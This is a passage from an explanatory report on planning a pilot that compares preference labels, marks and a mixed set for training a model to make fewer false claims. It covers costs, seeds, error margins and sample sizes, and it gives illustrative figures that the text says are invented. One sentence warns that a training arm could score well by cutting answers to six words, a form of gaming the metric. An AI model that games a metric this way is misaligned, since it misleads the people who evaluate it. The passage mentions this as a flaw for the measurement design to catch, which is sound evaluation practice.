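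The mixed arm needs no new labels. If the developer spends $2,000 on each of the other arms, combining a random half of each set makes a mixed set that also costs $2,000. A sensible order to start with is to train on the cheaper labels first and the more expensive ones second, as Mallen and Belrose did, and Gamazo Tejero and colleagues did too. Training on halves of the original sets also shows how quickly the gain from more labels is shrinking. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues reused labels in this way and found that the resulting bias had little effect on the splits they chose.

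The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Labels | False claims after spending $1,000 | After spending $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Preferences | 17% | 16% |
| Marks | 18% | 15% |
| Half the money on each | – | 14% |

A pilot that stopped at $1,000 would have shown better results from preferences, but at $2,000 marks produce better results. Spending the second $1,000 on marks reduced error by three points, compared with one point for preferences. The mixed set did better than either, so the developer should keep buying both and test whether the even split is still right as the dataset grows.

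The developer should measure accuracy on new prompts with a verifier that was not used in training, and have people check a sample of its verdicts. The developer should also count true claims as well as false ones, and have people or a separate model compare the answers for helpfulness. Otherwise, an arm could win by cutting answer A to its first six words. All arms should start from the same model, since *Balancing the Budget* found that spending even a small part of the budget on example answers could make later preference training much more effective.

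Each arm also needs several training runs with different random seeds. If the share of correct sentences typically varies by two points between runs of the same arm, then with three runs per arm, the number Wu and colleagues used, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two arms is about 4.5 points. That is larger than the 3.5-point difference between marks and preferences in their automatic scores. Ten runs per arm would reduce the margin to about 1.9 points. Drawing a new random subset of the labels for each run would also show how much the result depends on which answers were in the training data.

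The developer also needs about 1,250 test answers per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 25% in the share of answers with an error. Somewhat fewer are enough if all arms answer the same prompts. Having people score that many answers, at $17 or more per verdict, is too expensive for most pilots, so a verifier has to do most of the scoring.

The developer can keep all the pilot labels for the final training set, so the extra cost is in training and testing. After the pilot, the developer can spend the rest of the money in instalments and compare the gains again after each one. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues used eight instalments and found that three gave much less reliable results. Their method did well on three of the four datasets, but did less well by comparison on the underwater photographs as the budget grew. It assumed that accuracy would rise with the logarithm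 of the number of labels, which was not true for those photographs.
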